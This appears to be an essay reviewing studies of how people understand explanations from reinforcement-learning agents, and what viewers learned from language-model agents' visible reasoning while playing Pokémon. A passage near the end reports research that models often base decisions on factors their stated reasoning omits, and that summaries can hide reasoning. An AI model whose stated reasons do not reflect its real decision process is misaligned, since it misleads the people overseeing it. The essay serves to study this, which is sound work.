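In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested explanations on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. However, 97 of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so most were not novices at games. The experiment varied what participants saw and did not compare people with different backgrounds.

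The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each decision. It estimated separate values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. The total value of an action *a* in state *s* was the sum over the types *c*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*).

Suppose the agent expects that attacking a big fort will gain 90 points for damage to enemies and lose 30 for damage to friends, for a total of 60. Attacking a small fort would gain 70 and lose 5, for a total of 65. The totals show that the agent will attack the small fort. A separate bar for each type of reward also shows that it makes this choice because the reduced harm to friends outweighs the smaller gain.

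The researchers also made saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, rather than blurring parts of the picture. For example, they turned a friend into an enemy or altered an object's health by 30%, then measured how much the agent's values changed. This gave a separate map for each property, so the maps can show whether an object's health or its allegiance matters, while an Atari saliency map can show only that the object matters. The researchers could do this because the agent's input was separate layers of game data rather than the screen image.

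One group saw the reward bars, one saw the maps, one saw both, and one saw only the game. After 14 decisions, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005).

The bars may still have helped without the maps, since each group had only about 30 people and a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Taken together, the two groups that saw bars scored significantly higher than the two that did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

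The two explanations also helped people notice different things. Of the 15 people who realised that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent was "paranoid", meaning that it expected penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. This fault arose because the agent learned the value of its actions during training, while it was still trying some at random. The agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, so viewers who saw only its moves had little chance of noticing the fault.

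Participants also predicted each attack before they saw it. Their accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving during the session. People can therefore learn to describe an agent better without getting steadily better at predicting it.

### What an AI course changes

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) noted hints that people with technical knowledge of computing differ from others in how understandable they find an explanation and how much confidence it gives them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming.

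All participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves, chosen by one RL agent, but "thought out loud" in different ways. One gave reasons in ordinary language, written by a network similar to the one for Frogger. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the agent's *Q*-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action, as unlabeled numbers. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities.

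| Quality | Students of AI | People with no AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then moves, then numbers | Reasons and moves about equal, numbers last |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first, moves and numbers about equal | Reasons and moves about equal, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then moves | No clear preference |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then moves, then numbers | Reasons, then moves, then numbers |
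| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons first, moves and numbers about equal | Reasons and moves about equal, numbers last |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers meant an algorithm was behind its moves, though the same algorithm controlled all three robots. They also assumed they could use the numbers to fix the robot if it failed. Some people with no AI background were impressed by the numbers too, and one considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

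Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers. The criticism is fair, since hardly anyone knew what the numbers meant, and *Q*-values don't show why the agent prefers one action to another. But the numbers were the only output the agent used to choose its moves. It always took the action with the highest value, and a few students worked this out. The reasons came from a separate network designed to produce plausible ones, and both groups liked them at least as much as anything else. Knowing about AI did not make the students suspicious of well-written reasons. If anything, they preferred the reasons more consistently than the other group did.

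The two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked that they were similar in age and education, but one group were students at a single university and the other were people who do paid tasks online. The students had also recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, so people who build agents for a living might respond differently. Nobody had to predict a move, so the rankings show what people found convincing, not which group understood the robots better.

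### What people call human-like

Most of these studies had no correct answer against which to check people's judgements. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) had one, because people compared an agent with a real human player. Each judge watched six pairs of short videos of a character running to a target in a 3D game, and decided which character in each pair moved more like a human.

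The study included the "symbolic" and "hybrid" agents from the earlier *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* and confirms that both received game data, but only the hybrid agent also received an image. The image did not make the hybrid agent pass for a person, since the typical judge picked out the human in 83% of pairs whether the other video showed the hybrid or the symbolic agent.

The researchers then built a third agent with the same inputs as the hybrid one. They penalised it for swinging the camera, bumping into walls and moving too slowly, and gave it smaller turns to choose from. Judges' median accuracy at telling it from a person was 50%, the same as guessing. All three agents reached the target about equally quickly, so skill can't explain the difference in judges' accuracy.

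People more familiar with action games, or with this particular game, were no better at spotting the human. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like. They expect experience to matter more in the full game, which involves combat and teamwork.

When judges explained their choices, they mostly mentioned how smooth the movement was, whether the character seemed to know where it was going, and whether it responded to its surroundings. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but the accurate ones tended to see smooth movement as human, while the others more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Neither rule is reliable, since developers can train an agent to move smoothly, as they did in this study.

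Judges also disagreed about what "human" meant. One objected that a person would get hurt jumping from such a height, which doesn't apply to someone playing with a controller. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human because "this is something humans do when they get distracted". A human-similarity score can therefore combine different judgements, and AVA's raters may also have interpreted "human" differently.

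### Do experts notice more, or prefer what they know?

AVA's experts may have separated the agents so sharply because they noticed real differences that novices missed, or because they favored AVA for playing the way they had learned to play.

The experts probably did notice more about bug exploitation, because whether the computer opponent should chase a retreating army is a fact about the game, not a matter of taste. Artosis likewise quickly saw that something was wrong when AlphaStar kept marching its army across the map.

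It is more plausible that the ratings of reasoning coherence reflect a preference for familiar play. If the commentators had rated AlphaStar after its first few games, they would probably have marked it down for building extra workers, which turned out to be a good idea. Dodge and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 20 experienced players competed against StarCraft programs and ranked them. Their rankings differed from those used in AI competitions and depended heavily on the players' own skill. AVA had an advantage on reasoning coherence because its tactics probably come from what people write about StarCraft, and experts already approve of those tactics.

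Rewarding familiar tactics isn't a bias on the human-similarity scale, since the scale measures whether an agent plays as people do. The experts and novices differed most on this scale and least on coherence, which suggests that familiarity explains a good part of the difference. With three experts and two novices, however, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

A study could separate the two explanations by including human players with strange but effective styles. Raters would watch battles without knowing who was playing and say which players were human. Experts who notice real differences between human and machine play should recognise an unorthodox professional as human. Experts who mostly reward familiar tactics will mistake the professional for a machine, and may mistake an agent that uses standard tactics for a human.

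None of the people in these studies could read a vision-language model's reasoning, which might affect StarCraft experts and AI experts differently. Suppose an agent built 24 workers and wrote, "I am keeping spare workers in case of a raid." Artosis would probably have found this convincing, because he thought of the same reason. He could also have checked whether the extra workers helped. But a language model could have picked up that reason from people like him, and his knowledge of StarCraft would not tell him whether it influenced the decision. An AI expert might think of deleting the sentence to see whether the agent still builds 24 workers, but might not know that 24 is unusual.

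## What have people learned by watching language-model agents play in public?

Since February 2025, anyone online has been able to read a language model's reasoning while it plays, which none of the people in those studies could do. That month David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to finish Pokémon Red, with the model's reasoning shown beside the game. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks.

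In Pokémon Red and the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, beats eight gym leaders and finally becomes champion. The game mostly waits for input, so an agent can write at length before each move. Other developers soon started streams of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's models playing. The notice for one of these, *Livestream*, invited people to see how OpenAI's o3 "plans its next move, explains its reasoning".

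### What the agents received besides the picture

According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude received the screen's pixels, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reports that it also got its coordinates from the game's memory. Hershey said Claude was "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all" and kept trying to walk into walls. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that this version needed an overlay to make sense of the pixel art.

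Gemini had much more help. Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue in March 2025. According to his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Gemini had a grid drawn over each screenshot, data on the player's position and team, and a map that filled in as it explored. Viewers saw the map as a picture above the game, while Gemini received it as text. Other copies of Gemini planned routes and solved boulder puzzles, and every 25 turns another copy criticised the last 100 actions.

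*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) points out that both models read Pokémon screens badly and that Gemini had more detailed text to work from. Someone who compared the two streams without knowing this could easily have concluded that Gemini understood the game better.

For part of the game, Zhang stopped giving the agent pictures. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), records that the agent played about as well without them. A viewer who saw it walk around a lake would assume it had seen the lake, when it had probably read the word "water" in its map. The stream therefore gave viewers Gemini's reasons, but hardly showed them the game as Gemini perceived it.

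### Faults that showed up in the text

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard. On the game screen, this would have looked like aimless wandering. But Gemini's text showed that it believed the guard wanted Tea, and anyone who knew both versions could tell that this belief came from the remakes.

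For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The Gemini team think this prevented some of these errors, though it may also have kept the agent from using some knowledge that would have helped.

The Claude stream had longer delays. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) and its sequel, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), describe what kept going wrong. A regular viewer wrote most of both. Each step in the table is one round of reasoning.

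| Where Claude got stuck | Model | What viewers concluded | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a gym | Opus 4.5 | It was looking for an open path and overlooked a tree it could cut down | About 8,000 steps, or four days |
| An office building | Opus 4.5 | It thought items on the floor were worthless, and the key it needed was one of them | About 50,000 steps |
| A mansion with movable barriers | Opus 4.5 | It couldn't work out what the switches did, and wrote its mistakes down | About 112,000 steps |
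| A cave called Victory Road | Opus 4.6 | It couldn't see a switch on the floor, or saw it and ignored it | Months |

Outside the gym, Claude's reasoning showed that it tried to cut through the roof because it knew it had to cut something. In the office building, its reasoning explained why it failed but not why it eventually succeeded. Claude ignored the key for weeks and then picked it up one day, a decision that the viewer who wrote the account called inexplicable.

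In the last case, people who had watched the same agent disagreed about the cause. The 2026 account attributes it to Opus 4.6's poor vision. A commenter replied that Claude often noticed the odd-looking tile and even suggested it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or "floor decoration". If so, the model saw the tile but reasoned badly about it. The commenter may well be right, since the account's author admits to not following that run closely. However, the commenter was also relying on memory. A developer could check by showing the model a picture of the tile and asking what it might be.

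Such errors lasted when the agents wrote them into their notes. Claude's working memory covers only recent play, so it relies on what it has written down, and one false note could delay it for days. Gemini had the same problem, which Google's report calls "context poisoning". Once false information entered Gemini's goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to remove. In one case, Gemini suggested that a guard might move if the player walked into a house and out again.

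*On getting unstuck* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about its favourite stuck moments, also picked out false beliefs that it had written down and then treated as true. This agrees with what viewers observed, but it is weak confirmation because the model was explaining the play of earlier versions as well as its own, and it may have been repeating what viewers had written.

The length of Gemini's input caused some other loops. When it grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The Gemini team call this observation anecdotal, but the behavior resembles the replayed routes in Botos and colleagues' grid games.

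### The "panic" that viewers noticed

When Gemini's team was low on health or running out of uses of its moves, its reasoning repeatedly said that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Its play seemed to get worse during these periods. For example, it stopped using the copy of Gemini that planned its routes. This happened often enough that people in the stream's chat could recognise it as it was happening.

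Google's report calls this "Agent Panic" and says that the situations cause the model to "simulate" panic. The report describes a correlation that people noticed by watching but gives no count of how often the play got worse.

The repeated sentences may have caused the bad play, because they stayed in Gemini's input and could have made it less likely to follow the instruction to use the route planner. But the game is also harder with a weak team deep inside a maze, which could have produced both the frantic text and the mistakes. Viewers may also have been more likely to notice a mistake when the text beside it sounded frightened.

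Zhang could tell these explanations apart by restarting the agent from a saved moment and deleting the repeated sentences. If Gemini then used the route planner again, the sentences were probably part of the cause. If it didn't, the position would be a more likely cause.

Viewers could use this pattern without settling whether anything in the model resembles fear. Someone who had seen several of these episodes could read the third reminder to heal and predict that the agent would soon try to leave the cave.

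### An audience without a control group

The streams have advantages over the short replays that researchers usually show people. Gemini's first run lasted 813 hours and its second 406.5, so viewers could see the same habit many times in different places. They also saw failures that nobody had planted.

However, the viewers chose to watch, and most were probably fond of the game or interested in AI. The 2026 account of Claude's victory says that "we all wanted the AIs to win." Nobody assigned a comparison group to watch the same hours without the text, so we cannot tell how much the reasoning added to what a patient Pokémon player would have worked out from the screen.

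People also tend to read human motives into the text. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes Claude as more likely to mistake something for an elevator when it badly wants to find one. It then warns against taking this language literally and suggests that the model's attention mechanisms filter out whatever seems irrelevant. This more scientific-sounding explanation is also a guess, because the author watched a stream and did not examine the network.

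Some viewers made checkable predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus about when Claude would finish the game. One participant, who posted reports from the stream, recalls that the 2025 forecasts were far too optimistic, partly because of those reports. From February 2026, the forecasts were mostly for May or June, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished in May. Forecasters could have reached this accuracy by counting badges, without reading any of Claude's reasoning.

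Comparing one model with the next is also difficult. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* describes the Claude stream as the best test of underlying progress, because its program gives the model less help than other programs do. But Hershey changed that program too. For Opus 4.7 he added tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and let the model press more buttons per step. He had also removed a second copy of Claude that used to criticise the first. Viewers who thought Opus 4.7 was better at getting unstuck may have been right, but the program had changed along with the model.

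### Full reasoning and summaries

The gaming site Mein-MMO made the stated-reasons claim in its most confident form in *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. It told readers that a window beside GPT-5's game contained all of the model's considerations, so that "it is always clear what the gameplay decisions are based on".

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it made the model's reasoning visible "in raw form", partly so that people could understand and check its answers. But it warned that it didn't know whether the text reflected what was really happening in the model. Its research so far suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention. Even the complete text could therefore leave out the reason for a move, as controlled tests of faithfulness have also found.

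Anthropic made less of the reasoning text available with later models. Its *Extended thinking* explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returns its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary written by a different model. Customers who want the full version must contact their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service. From Claude 5 onwards, the reasoning is hidden by default and developers must request a summary, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking models*.

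These rules apply to customers, so we can't tell from them what the Claude stream displayed. Hershey works for Anthropic and may have had access to the full text. But an independent developer who streams a recent Claude model can normally show only summaries.

A summary of Gemini's reasoning could have hidden its "panic". Viewers recognised it because the same worry kept recurring, and a good summary would replace twenty reminders to heal with one. With a summary, observers also have to judge whether it matches the reasoning, in addition to whether the reasoning matches the decision.

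OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply or act. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some idea of how much this hidden text can affect performance. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its official program kept a record of GPT-5.6 Sol's moves, with brief notes, but discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. When OpenAI both kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

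GPT-5.6 Sol could reason before every move in both conditions, unlike the models in Botos and colleagues' experiment, so the loss of current reasoning can't explain the difference. But OpenAI reports only the combined effect of its two changes, so the old reasoning may account for only part of the gain. If the old reasoning did help, someone who read only the brief notes would have missed text that influenced later moves.

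### Agents that see more and show less

By mid-2026, some agents no longer needed data from the game's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Pokémon Red, on a public stream using only the screen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 also beat FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness", meaning the surrounding program gave it little besides screenshots. Anthropic's time-lapse video of this shows the route but not the reasons for it.

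In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze (2026) built a similar program and published the full logs. The model, Fable 5, received only screenshots and its own notes, and was told not to rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

The logs show that Fable 5 was using its memory of the game anyway. On turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop, but it didn't receive the item until turn 219, so the name could not have come from the screen.

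A model's prior knowledge of a game weakens the shared-view claim even for agents that receive only pixels. The mines in Minesweeper move each game, but Pokémon has the same towns, characters and errands every time, and a model trained on the internet has probably read many guides to them. A viewer who doesn't know the game can see the same picture as the agent and not know why it is heading for the shop.

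qingze's logs contain only summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, so phrases such as "I'm trying to recall" may not be its own words. The note about the parcel is better evidence, because Fable 5 wrote it itself, to use later.

The same model did much worse in Pokémon Crystal, which is set mainly in a different region. In 763 turns, including restarts, it never got across one early route. In qingze's view, this is because the model remembers that region less well. That is plausible, but the route may also be harder to cross, and there was only one FireRed run to compare it with.

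Reading the logs also helped qingze fix a fault. In an earlier run, a small model had written "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. qingze therefore instructed the model in later runs to treat its notes as guesses and retest them.

A September 2026 stream of Pokémon Red shows viewers an AI system's odds instead of its reasons. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes the system, which is not a language model and picks each action from a list of options. It finished the game in under a week. On the stream's website, Mathiesen tells viewers in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that a panel beside the game shows every decision and Jev's odds.

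Like the *Q*-values on the robot's display, these odds don't explain why Jev prefers an option, even if it really uses them to choose. A viewer who sees an option at 99% can still expect Jev to choose it again in the same situation. But viewers may give Jev too much credit, because the odds don't include the reasoning of Claude Opus 5, the language model that coached it through its dead ends. A viewer who sees Jev finally turn around may think it worked out the way by itself, when the idea came from Claude.
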